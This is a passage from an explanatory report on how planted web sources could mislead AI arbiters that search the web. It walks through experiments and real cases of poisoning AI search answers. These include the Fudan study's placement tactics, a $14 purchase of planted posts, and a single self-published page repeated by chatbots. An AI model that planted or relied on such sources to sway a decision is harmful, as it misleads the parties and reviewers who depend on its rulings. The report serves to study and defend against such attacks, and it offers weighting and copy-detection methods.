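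*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Li and colleagues which found that current search agents follow up and cross-check, often diluting the effect of a single injected page. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add one coordinated entry to the results of every query. The survey also describes SafeSearch, a test in which one unreliable website among real search results misled the most vulnerable system in 90.5 percent of cases. Claims that were hard to verify were the most dangerous. These findings are compatible if dilution depends on what else the agent can find. An agent can check a false report of the May hailstorm against the weather service's information, but it has no such source for a false report of the phone call.

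Wang and colleagues' benchmark has six possible verdicts, which makes its absolute figures look worse than an arbiter's would. A system that rates a false claim "mostly false" is marked wrong, although an arbiter choosing between yes and no would probably have decided correctly. The partial-credit scores correct for much of this, but they still fall sharply. The direct method on GPT-5.4 scored 77.2 with no poisoning and 37.2 with three altered documents. The measure used by He and colleagues counts only complete reversals, which is closer to what a losing party would care about.

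Each configuration in the benchmark also ran only once. With 638 claims, an accuracy near 50 percent has a sampling error of about four points either way, so the clean results do not establish which method is best. The drop of more than 42 points for RAFTS is far too large to be chance. DRNoise ran every configuration three times, and the results differed by only a few points between runs.

Real disputes may be harder than the tests because they can depend on private facts that no model learned in training, such as whether a particular owner approved a roofing membrane. Most of the claims in the benchmark are public, so a model may already know the answer. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why accuracy stayed above zero even when every document was false. The experiments closest to a private dispute are the two with invented records and invented webs, in which a single false document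 caused very large losses.

The tests are harder than real disputes in another respect, because no opponent took part who could tell the system that a document had been altered. In an arbitration, the owner might have his own copy of the site diary and could show that the April page did not mention a phone call until June.

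## Planting on the open web: experiments and real cases

Security researchers and a journalist have tested whether live commercial services would return a planted page when searching the open web. The laboratory experiments did not test this. In real cases, people with a stake in a decision have also changed the source it depended on, or tried to.

### What ten AI search platforms cite

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in China ran the broadest experiment, described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They studied ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese service Doubao. These consumer services look up web pages and write an answer with citations. They work much like an AI arbiter that searches the web, except that they don't rule on disputes.

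In March 2026 the researchers put 120 questions to each platform, about half in Chinese and half in English. The questions covered products, technical details, news and matters of opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites, and some platforms relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin, a Chinese service, took 70.8 percent of its citations from its twenty most-cited sites, compared with 20.5 percent for DeepSeek. On average, any two platforms had only about six of their top twenty sites in common.

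Some of the Chinese platforms also favoured their owners' sites. About 26 percent of Doubao's citations went to sites belonging to its parent company, ByteDance, more than 13 times the share those sites received on the other platforms. An operator's choice of search tool therefore partly determines whose pages an arbiter will read. A disputant who knows which tool the arbiter uses can find out which sites it favours by asking it questions.

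Liu and colleagues then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited web addresses. Fifteen of the sites had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. The cited pages may still be reliable, because the researchers assessed whole sites, not single pages, and a site that anyone can post to may also carry a manufacturer's genuine instructions. The weakness is that the company choosing the citations doesn't control who publishes on the sites it cites.

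### Articles about things that do not exist

In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine sites that the platforms already tended to cite. The articles covered three subjects: an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each contained names or figures that appeared nowhere else on the web, so the researchers could recognize their material in an answer even without a citation. Every day for a week, they asked each platform five questions on each subject.

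| Subject | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table overstate the articles' success, because they count a platform's answers only from the day it first cited an article on that subject. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5 percent contained a marker. For the engineering method alone, 129 answers cited an article. That subject had at most 350 answers (five questions on ten platforms for seven days), so at least 37 percent of the week's answers on it cited an article.

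An answer can cite false material without being influenced by it. Perplexity cited articles about the engineering method in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Repeating a marker is a better sign of influence, but an answer that repeated an invented figure only to question it would also count. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the platforms presented the claims as true or whether readers believed them.

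The weak result for junior programmers fits the idea that existing coverage dilutes the effect of a planted article. But the keyboard had no existing coverage either, and only three platforms cited it, possibly because a question about which keyboard to buy has many good answers that don't mention the invented one. A platform has fewer other sources to turn to when asked whether a named roofing membrane had a certificate in March, so that question is probably closer to the engineering method. The three subjects differ in too many ways to settle this, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated a cause.

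They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park. Each subject got three articles, on the publishing sites that had worked best in the first test. For nine of the ten subjects, at least one answer cited an article or repeated a marker, but the results varied widely. Eight platforms cited the articles about an invented photography project, which appeared in 58.1 percent of the answers about it. No platform cited the articles about a scented storage box, apparently because the platforms misread or rewrote the product's name. Across all ten subjects, 32.4 percent of answers cited an article and 28.8 percent contained a marker.

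DeepSeek cited none of the ten, and had cited none of the articles in the first week's test either. It may have filtered them out, or its index may take longer than a week to add new pages. Either way, the result applies to DeepSeek's consumer search service, and an arbiter that used DeepSeek's language model with another company's search engine could not count on the same result.

Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that this method can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They mostly used invented subjects with no competing pages, so that they could trace any effect without doing harm. They also expect the exact percentages to change as the platforms change.

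### Placement, volume and deletion

Where an article appeared mattered more than the number of articles. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers wrote pairs of matched articles with conflicting claims. They put one article in each pair on a site the platforms often cited and the other on a site the platforms seldom or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer. It took at least 20 articles on a less-cited site to match that first appearance. Forty articles on the researchers' own website went uncited for a week.

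They did not test every destination on every kind of site, so these numbers do not measure how much more effective good placement is than bad. Still, a disputant who fills a new website with articles may well achieve nothing in the time available. Guerra and colleagues' pages on new, unpromoted sites failed in the same way.

More articles on a single favoured site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. One article received 24 citations across the ten platforms, and 20 articles received 128. The researchers tested each quantity on a different invented subject, so some of the difference may come from the subjects. If they asked each of their five questions once per platform, as their description suggests, there were only 50 answers per subject, so some answers must have cited several planted articles. A claim with three citations looks better supported to someone checking an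 arbiter's draft than a claim with one, even if the same person wrote all three pages.

Some platforms kept citing articles after they were deleted. The researchers removed all 27 articles from the first test after eleven days, but Doubao went on citing the engineering method for the remaining four days of measurement, and several other platforms continued at a low level. A party could therefore take down a planted page while an arbiter still relied on a stored copy, and the other side would be unable to open the cited page to rebut it.

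### Thirteen posts for $14

In another test, Liu and colleagues paid a commercial service to do the planting. They found 13 companies that advertised generative engine optimization or closely related work. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content, which is ordinary marketing. Some also offered to place content on outside sites (three according to the paper's text, six according to its table).

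The team posed as researchers who wanted publicity for a recent publication and bought one vendor's cheapest option, for $14, to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of confirming payment, the vendor had delivered 13 public posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the fictitious details, which no platform had mentioned before the purchase.

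This was a single purchase from one vendor, and the paper reports success on one platform. The case shows that a party to a dispute can try this without technical skill or much money, but not how often such orders work. The posts came from existing accounts with a history of unrelated commercial content. If the roofer had placed the order, the owner could not have traced the posts to him from the pages alone. The payment would be the clearest link, and only the roofer and the vendor would have a record of it.

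### One page on a reporter's own site

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, misled AI tools with far less effort. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he was tipped off that people could change what AI tools say by publishing a single article on their own websites. To test this, he wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic, and attributed the ranking to a supposed contest in South Dakota. By the next day, tools including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

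The choice of subject may explain much of why Germain succeeded while the 40 articles on the Fudan researchers' own website went uncited. People had already written about the travel destinations in the Fudan articles. Germain's subject was hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed essentially no searches for it. Hardly anyone had a reason to write about it, so his page probably had no competition. His site also existed before the test, and search companies may already have known about it.

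Germain's page may also have worked partly by chance, and a failed attempt would have been less likely to become a news story. His test still shows that one self-published page can be enough, though 40 were too few in the Fudan experiment. The odds for a page about a roofing membrane on its manufacturer's established website can't be estimated from either result, but that page would share Germain's advantages of an existing site and little competition.

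Three months later, Google reworded its spam policy, which now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Violations can make a page ineligible to appear in search results. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the change to 15 May and reports that it introduced no new rules. According to eWeek, Google also says the change clarifies rules it already enforced, so the new wording does not prove that Germain's test forced the company to act.

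The policy also offers an arbiter only limited protection. It applies to Google Search, so an arbiter that uses another index gets no benefit. Google can detect bulk spam from patterns across many pages, but a single article about one warehouse roof creates no such pattern. Somebody would probably have to report the page, and the owner can do that only if he learns it exists.

### A map that changed for one night

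The made-up claims in these experiments were designed to be harmless, but in November 2025 someone changed a source that decided who won a bet. Polymarket offered a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November. The contract relied on an online map of the front line maintained by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington. According to a copy of the contract's rules on the website Struct, a particular intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on that map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, even if Russia later lost control of it.

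Just before the contract was settled, someone at the institute edited the map to show that Russia had taken the intersection, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, which cites the technology news site 404 Media. There was little sign of such an advance on the ground. Polymarket paid the winners, and the change was gone by the next morning.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, apologized, and said it had removed the edit before work began the next day. The statement does not name the person responsible, give a motive or mention Polymarket. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* infers a motive, reporting that it "looks like" someone invented the advance to manipulate gambling markets.

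The inference is reasonable, because a false advance over the very intersection that decided a bet, hours before the deadline, would be a remarkable accident. But the published times don't quite agree. According to 404 Media, the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was early morning in Washington, many hours before the night given in the institute's statement. The case meets two parts of the definition of planting, because somebody changed a source and concealed their part in it. The intention to mislead whoever settled the contract is likely but unproven without evidence about who made the edit and whether they or an associate had placed a bet.

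No reports suggest that an AI system settled this contract, but one would probably have done no better. An arbiter that opened the map, found the intersection and read the colour correctly would have answered "yes", which was arguably the right answer because the contract's rules made the shading decisive. Improving the model's reading would not have helped, because the false information was on the one page that the contract required it to use. If the contract followed Polymarket's usual procedure, people had only two hours to challenge the false answer, and few may have been checking the map on a Saturday night.

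After the incident, the Institute for the Study of War began adding one note to the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. An arbiter could wait for the final note before reading the map. An insider's edit could still mislead the arbiter if colleagues didn't notice it before the end of the day, but changing the map for a few hours overnight would no longer be enough.

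### Bettors and a war reporter

In March 2026 bettors tried to change a news report by pressuring the reporter who wrote it. On 10 March an Iranian missile came down in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, with more than $14 million wagered. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count, so the outcome might depend on whether a whole missile had landed or only fragments of an intercepted one. The Times of Israel's military correspondent had reported that a missile struck open ground.

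*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) is that correspondent's own account of what followed. The first email politely claimed that the city and the ambulance service had since corrected their statements, and asked him to update his article or explain why he was sure. He replied that the Israeli military had told him the object was a warhead, and that the footage showed an explosion far too large for a fragment. More people then made the same request. Another journalist passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who admitted placing bets and had offered that journalist a share of his winnings for getting the report changed.

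The reporter then received death threats. One person wrote that the report would cost bettors $900,000 and gave him deadlines for changing it. This account comes mostly from the reporter himself, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages. The reporter went to the police and did not change his article. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

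The pressure failed, but somebody also planted a source. Fabian describes a fabricated screenshot of an email in which he appeared to confirm that the missile had been intercepted and to promise a correction. People on X then asked him whether it was genuine. A searching arbiter that read posts on X could have taken the screenshot for the reporter's own admission of error. It would have been more persuasive than an anonymous blog, because an author's admission that he was wrong usually deserves some weight. The arbiter could have guarded against it by checking whether the article had changed.

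If the reporter had given in, an arbiter would have had no such check. The false version would have appeared under his name in an established newspaper, and a filter based on a site's reputation would have let it through. It would have resembled the altered documents that did the most damage in the laboratory. An arbiter might have noticed that the altered article conflicted with other outlets, which had already repeated the original report. One of the bettors complained about this repetition, citing an article in India's Economic Times, which he confused with The Economist.

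But a newspaper cannot treat every request for a correction as an attack. Reporters make mistakes, and the first email would have been proper if its claim had been true. The sender's stake in the contract was a reason for the reporter to check more carefully, but the sender did not mention it.

### Betting markets as a list of targets

Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) argues that prediction markets give publishers of false stories a list of subjects on which a false story could make money. Alethea sells services that monitor such stories, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. The logic is still sound, because a public contract shows what people have bet on and how much is at stake, and it often concerns a question on which no official source has yet commented.

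Alethea's examples are weaker than its argument. It counted about 1,600 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 alleging that Tim Cook was stepping down as head of Apple, and the posts peaked when the betting odds were highest. But on 20 April Apple announced that he would step down in September, so the rumours were at least partly right. Posts alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy also rose along with the betting odds. But Beyond Meat published its quarterly results at the same time, and bad results could have caused both increases. Alethea does not claim a causal link between the bets and the posts.

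### Backdated copies in copyright claims

People have also used false dates to get genuine articles removed from search results. Under American copyright law, a search engine that promptly removes a link after a valid complaint is protected from liability for it. Someone who wants to hide an unflattering news report can copy it to another website, give the copy an earlier date and complain that the newspaper stole it. *Over Thirty Thousand DMCA Notices Reveal an Organized Attempt to Abuse Copyright Law* (Tewari, 2022), by a researcher at the takedown-request archive Lumen, describes an organized pattern of such abuse.

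The backdated copy is a planted source that misleads only through its date. A reviewer who compared the two pages would find them otherwise identical and might reasonably credit the one that appeared older.

A successful complaint also changes what other people can find. If the roofer got a search engine to remove a local newspaper's report about his earlier leaking roofs, an arbiter that used that engine might find only favourable pages about him. Those pages would be genuine, but one of the parties would have made the selection. An independent web archive that saved the newspaper's page on the day of publication could expose the false date, but the reviewer would have to think to look there.

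### Wikipedia articles and Irish judges

Human judges also use what they can easily find online. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Trial by Internet*, a randomized experiment with Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Law students wrote more than 150 articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers published a random half of them and held back the rest. Because the selection was random, the importance of a decision could not explain any consistent difference between the two groups of decisions.

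Publishing an article about a decision increased its citations in later judgments by more than 20 percent. The effect was concentrated in the High Court, which sits below the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal. The researchers also found signs that the articles had influenced the wording of judgments.

The experiment was not planting, because the students were not trying to help a litigant and the articles were meant to be accurate. It also measured which precedents judges cited, not what they believed about disputed facts, and a judge may cite one more precedent without changing the outcome. But unlike the tests on AI platforms, it measured an effect on the reasoning of real decision makers in real cases. It also weakens the idea that a human reviewer will necessarily catch what an AI arbiter misses. A judge or arbitrator who checks a draft by searching the web may find the same planted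 page that misled the software.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how much the pro-Russian Pravda network affects chatbots and why. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. It attributed this to a deliberate effort to fill the web with material for AI systems to absorb. Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of only 5 percent and concluded that data voids were a better explanation than successful grooming (publishing material to shape what language models say).

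The two percentages are not directly comparable. Some of NewsGuard's prompts treated the false claim as true or asked the chatbot to write it up as a story, which makes a false answer more likely. The studies also covered different claims and chatbots.

The two explanations are also compatible, since one concerns why the network publishes and the other when its pages reach an answer. The network may well be aiming at AI systems but succeeding only on topics nobody else has written about. The Fudan results support the view that data voids matter, because articles on the well-covered debate about programmers did much worse than those on the invented engineering method. They also suggest that publishing many pages doesn't make up for poor placement, but neither finding shows what the network's owners intend.

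A more recent case offers better evidence of intent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a website that presented itself as an American think tank. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian described the aim as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Such payments are good evidence of who was behind the pages and why, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

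A page can mislead an arbiter even if its publisher never aimed at one, so data voids matter here whatever the Pravda network intends.

### Whether anyone has planted a source against an AI arbiter

None of these experiments and cases is confirmed to involve someone planting a source to mislead an AI arbiter. The Fudan researchers and Germain targeted consumer search tools with harmless made-up information. The bettors who threatened the reporter wanted to influence a contract on Polymarket, where people make the final decision in a dispute. The motive for the map edit is unproven. The copyright complaints targeted search companies' review process, and the two propaganda operations were not aimed at any particular dispute.

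This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Few AI arbiters have had both the authority to decide and the ability to search. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator considers only what the parties file, and UMA's searching bot was not submitting proposals as of June 2025, so until recently there was little to gain. A successful attempt would also be hard to discover, because arbitration is usually private and the losing side might see at most a citation to an ordinary-looking trade article.

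## How to weigh a source of unknown origin

An arbiter that finds an ordinary-looking trade article usually can't tell whether a party planted it, but still has to decide how much weight to give it. That depends on whether the source is usually right, whether it has an interest in the outcome, whether it is independent of the other sources, and when it published the version the arbiter is reading. These are separate questions, so simply calling the source reliable or unreliable is too crude.

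A source can do well on some of these and badly on others. The Institute for the Study of War is a serious research organization with no known stake in the bet on Myrnohrad, yet its map was wrong for one night. The membrane's manufacturer has an obvious interest in the certificate but knows its number better than almost anyone. Two careful newspapers can print the same mistake because both took it from one news agency.

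### The weight of a page that a party may have planted

Suppose the arbiter searches for the certificate and finds an article on a trade site saying that the testing body issued it in March. Let *r* be the chance that a genuine page like this turns up if the claim is true, and *f* the chance that one turns up through honest error if the claim is false. Let *q* be the chance that the party who benefits plants such a page and the search returns it. Assume for now that *q* is the same whether the claim is true or false, and that the arbiter can't tell a planted page from a genuine one.

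If the claim is true, the arbiter finds nothing only when no genuine page turns up, which has probability 1 − *r*, and no planted page does either, which has probability 1 − *q*. The chance of finding at least one page is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). The same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*) if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the page should multiply the arbiter's odds:

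[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)] / [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)]

The table applies this to two kinds of product, using invented figures. The trade press covers the first kind well (*r* = 0.6, *f* = 0.02). The second is an obscure product in a data void, like the membrane on the warehouse (*r* = 0.05, *f* = 0.001). The percentages are the probabilities an arbiter would reach if it began with even odds.

| Chance of planting (*q*) | Well-covered product | Obscure product |
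|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (97%) | 50 (98%) |
| 0.01 | 20 (95%) | 5.4 (84%) |
| 0.1 | 5.4 (84%) | 1.4 (59%) |
| 0.3 | 2.3 (70%) | 1.1 (53%) |

If nobody planted articles, the one about the obscure product would be the stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would write about its certificate by mistake. But genuine articles about the product are so rare that even a small chance of planting outweighs them. With a 1 percent chance of planting, the article about the obscure product is only as strong as the other article would be with a 10 percent chance.

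The likelihood ratio is at most 1/*q*, however reliable genuine pages of that kind are, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least *q*. If *q* = 0.3, the limit is about 3.3. An arbiter can therefore treat such a page as strong evidence only if it has a reason to think planting is unlikely, however much it trusts the trade press.

*q* depends on the page as well as on the party. The roofer can buy posts on sites that sell them, but he can't add entries to the testing body's register. If *r* and *f* for the register are 0.6 and 0.02 and *q* is only 0.001, an entry there has a likelihood ratio of about 29, compared with 1.1 for the trade article about the same membrane. If the arbiter finds both, it should rely on the register and can mostly ignore the article.

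Nobody has measured how often disputants plant sources, so any single value of *q* is a guess. One reason to set it high is that the Fudan researchers paid only $14 for 13 posts, far less than the roofer's $18,000, but many planted pages never appear in a search, which is a reason to set it lower. An arbiter can try several values and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the other evidence gives a well-covered product a 25 percent chance of having had its certificate. The article raises this to 64 percent if *q* is 0.1, but only to 43 percent if *q* is 0.3. If the roofer has to show that the certificate more likely than not existed, the decision depends on the guess about planting, so the arbiter would do better to look for another source than to pick a value.

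If a party with a true claim is as likely to plant sources as a party with a false one, the possibility of planting doesn't change how much an empty search counts as evidence. The chance of finding nothing includes the factor 1 − *q* whether the claim is true or false, so the factor cancels in the likelihood ratio and leaves (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). For the well-covered product, this ratio is about 0.41.

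### If only the party with a false claim plants

Many people would expect liars to do most of the planting. If a party with a true claim never plants, the top of the fraction is *r*. At *q* = 0.3, the fraction for the article about the well-covered product falls only slightly, from 2.3 to 1.9. The fraction for the article about the obscure product falls from 1.1 to 0.17, so that article now counts against the roofer. An arbiter that began with even odds would put the chance of a certificate at only 14 percent after reading that article, even though it reports that one exists.

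In a data void, the weight of a page depends almost entirely on whether parties with true claims or parties with false claims are more likely to plant pages. When *r* and *f* are both close to zero, the likelihood ratio is roughly the chance that a party with a true claim plants a page divided by the chance that a party with a false claim does.

That comparison probably depends on which fact is in dispute. A roofer whose membrane really had a certificate could ask the manufacturer for a copy and file it, so he has little need for a trade article. If a new article turns up instead of a copy, some suspicion is reasonable. But nobody recorded the phone call, so a roofer who remembers it truthfully has no more proof than one who made it up, and may feel more entitled to create some.

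An arbiter should still be slow to count a page against the party it favours. If arbiters did so routinely, the owner could discredit the roofer by planting a clumsy article in his favour. The arbiter would first need evidence of who arranged the page, such as a payment or an account name. Without that, a likelihood ratio near 1 is safer because it leaves the odds nearly unchanged.

### Three pages with one origin

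Suppose the search returns three articles about the well-covered product's certificate, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If they are independent, the arbiter can multiply the ratios to get about 12, which raises even odds to a probability of 92 percent. But if the second and third articles were copied from the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was right. The combined ratio is then still 2.3, and the probability is only 70 percent. Counting the copies as separate evidence is a mistake called false corroboration, in which several sources seem to agree independently but go back to one origin.

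Three pages can even be weaker evidence than one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone has planted three articles, and otherwise none are planted. Suppose also that three genuine writers decide independently whether to publish, each with probability 0.6 if the claim is true. All three articles then appear with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6³ = 0.45 if the claim is true, and almost exactly 0.30 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, because three genuine writers seldom all cover the same certificate, while a party who plants articles always places all three.

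Sources can falsely corroborate each other even when nobody has planted them. In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, a search-engine optimization specialist, describes how AI search tools reported a Google update that never happened. In 2025 she asked one of them, Perplexity, for news in her field, and it described a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that September. She knew that Google had not named such updates in years. Perplexity had cited two marketing agencies' blogs that contained made-up, apparently AI-written details. Several other sites had also repeated the story, and when Ray wrote about it in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were still describing the update's effects.

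Ray's theory is that one AI-written article invented the update, and that sites that automatically collect and rewrite such articles repeated it until it had many citations. She did not trace the copying from site to site, but it is hard to believe that the sites independently invented the same update with nearly the same name and the same month. An arbiter that counted the sites would have found the update well supported, but a search for Google's own announcement would have turned up none.

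In January 2026 Ray published an AI-generated article on her own blog about another invented update, which she claimed Google had approved "between slices of leftover pizza." Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, were repeating the claim, and they included the pizza detail when she asked. ChatGPT also repeated the claim but added that it didn't match Google's formal communications. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it. The pizza detail is a useful marker because any later page that mentions it must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from her.

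Web pages repeated one another's mistakes long before AI wrote them. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. AI-written pages may make the problem worse. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports simulations by Graphite, a firm that advises companies, in which AI search models that relied on AI-generated reference material became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. If the same happens on the real web, pages will agree more often, but their agreement won't be better evidence.

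### Detecting copies

Database researchers have worked on a version of this problem called truth discovery, in which the task is to pick the correct value when many sources give different ones. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look for copying in the mistakes that sources share. Two sources that give the same correct value may have found it independently. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two sources that make the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin.

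Their formula for the probability of copying has three settings. For their test on real data, they set an independent source's error rate at 20 percent, the number of possible wrong values at 100, and the copied share of a copier's data at 80 percent. With those settings, each false value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. Each shared true value multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2. A source that copies from one other then gets a fifth of a vote, since it may have found the value itself. If the second and third of three trade articles copied the first, the claim would have 1.4 votes, not 3.

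This reasoning seems circular, because the program needs to know which values are false to detect copying, and needs to know which sources copied to decide which values are false. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the program makes a first guess at the true values, estimates which sources copied from which, uses that estimate to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the answers settle.

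A test of the method used 877 bookshops that listed computer-science books on AbeBooks. The shops gave as many as 23 different author lists for a single book. For 100 randomly chosen books, a simple vote among the shops matched the authors named on the cover 71 percent of the time. Giving less weight to lists that seemed copied from other shops raised this to 83 percent, and also weighting each shop by its estimated accuracy raised it to 87 percent. Treating similar lists as partial agreement brought it to 89 percent.

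Weighting shops by accuracy without checking for copying was right only 79 percent of the time, and in a simulation with many copiers it did worse than a simple vote. The program judged accuracy partly by agreement with other sources, so a group of copiers made one another look accurate. A shop's size and how widely it was copied were also poor guides to its accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right just 58 percent of the time.

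The method is less suited to a dispute over one fact. In another simulation, the researchers started with 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added falsifiers, which were sources designed to make the program accept a false value. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed if 999 of them copied everything from the other one. But four were enough if the first was right about everything else and the other three copied 80 percent of its data and filled in the rest at random. Changing five values at once took more than 700 falsifiers of this kind, but a disputant usually has to change only one. Four trade sites that each had sound articles about roofing and one false article about the certificate would resemble the four falsifiers.

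An arbiter also has much less to compare. The bookshops shared many titles, but three articles about one membrane may share only a date and a product code. A shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400 when there are 100 possible wrong values, but only by about 8 when there are two. On a yes-or-no question, the arbiter can learn very little about copying from the answer, so it has to compare incidental details. If all three articles give the membrane's thickness as 1.7 millimetres and the manufacturer sells it only at 1.5, they very likely share a source.

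Language models make it easy to reword a page, so identical sentences are no longer a reliable sign of copying. Shared factual errors are more likely to survive a rewrite, though a careful planter could vary those too. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, found that looking for copies could make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower. That slowdown is a problem for a search engine with millions of pages, but it doesn't matter for an arbiter with ten.

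### How intelligence services and asylum agencies grade sources

Intelligence analysts have graded sources of uncertain origin since the 1940s with a system called the Admiralty Code. Valentina Dragos posted the wording of a NATO version from January 2003, since replaced, on a research working group's forum. That version gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A for a completely reliable source to E for an unreliable one, and F marks a source that nobody has used before. The numbers run from 1 for information that other sources confirm to 5 for improbable information, and 6 marks information whose truth cannot be judged.

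Assessors must choose the letter and the number separately. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, while a report from the same source that nobody can assess gets B6. A new trade site would get F rather than E, because the arbiter has no reason to distrust it but also no track record to judge it by.

The scheme gives information a 1 only if the assessor can state with certainty that it comes from a different source than the existing information. If nobody can guarantee independence, the highest grade is 2, however many reports agree. Three matching articles about the certificate could therefore earn at most a 2 until the arbiter knew where each writer got the date.

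However, neither grade records whether the source has an interest in the matter or when it made the statement. The letter also reflects past performance, so the Myrnohrad map would probably have earned an A or a B on the night it was wrong. Someone planting a false source can also build a good record first, as the most successful simulated falsifiers did.

People also find it hard to combine the two grades. In an earlier experiment, analysts who were asked twice about the same item gave less consistent answers when its grades conflicted, as in A5, than when they matched, as in A1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) followed this up by asking 74 intelligence analysts and 175 nonexperts to rate information that carried such codes. A label such as F2 is clearer than "fairly reliable", but somebody still has to turn it into a probability. An arbiter's operator could specify how, so that identical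 reports don't get different weights on different days.

Asylum officers face a problem closer to the arbiter's. They often have to decide whether an attack took place in a distant village when they have few outside sources and the applicant's future depends on the answer. The *Country of Origin Information (COI) Report Methodology* (2023) sets the rules for researchers at the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), who write the background reports. They have to ask who provided the information, what it contains, why the source provided it, how the source gathered and presented it, and when. Unlike the NATO grades, these questions cover the source's interest and the date. The text dates from 2019, but the agency still uses it. According to EUAA's *Quality control* (2026), reviewers checked a report completed in January 2026 against the same method.

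EUAA warns its researchers about "round tripping", where secondary sources cite one another instead of the original. In its example, a 2005 government report uses a 2004 human rights report, and a newspaper quotes the government in 2006. A researcher who cites only the newspaper makes the 2004 information look two years newer than it is. Citing all three as agreeing is false corroboration, and so is citing two newspapers that relied on the same agency report.

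The arbiter should trace each claim back to the first source that documented it. For the certificate, it would open the link in the trade article and keep following links until it reached the testing body or ran out of links. If the trail ends at an article with no stated source, the arbiter should count that article and everything that depends on it as one source, with the weight of that article.

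When there is only one source, EUAA expects researchers to say so and to consider whether others usually report on the subject, whether censorship might have silenced them, and whether this source was uniquely placed to know. Answering these questions amounts to estimating *r*. If nobody normally covers a subject, the lack of a second report doesn't count against the first, but the table above shows that the possibility of planting also outweighs a lone report more easily. It matters more whether the source is uniquely placed to know, as the testing body is about its own certificates.

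### Archives, timestamps and signed files

The last of the four questions, when a source published something, is the easiest to check by technical means. Unchecked dates can be badly misleading. The false report about United Airlines was an article on the company's real 2002 bankruptcy that resurfaced in 2008 as though it were news.

A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, stores copies of pages and records when it collected them. A copy shows that the address delivered that content to the archive at that time, so the arbiter doesn't have to rely on the date printed on the page. It doesn't show who wrote the page or whether the page is true. The first copy also doesn't show when the page first appeared, since it may have been online for years before then. Two copies collected a month apart don't show what the page contained in between, so the archive could easily have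 missed a map that changed for one night. Anyone can also ask the Wayback Machine to save a page, so a planter can get an accurate record of a false article.

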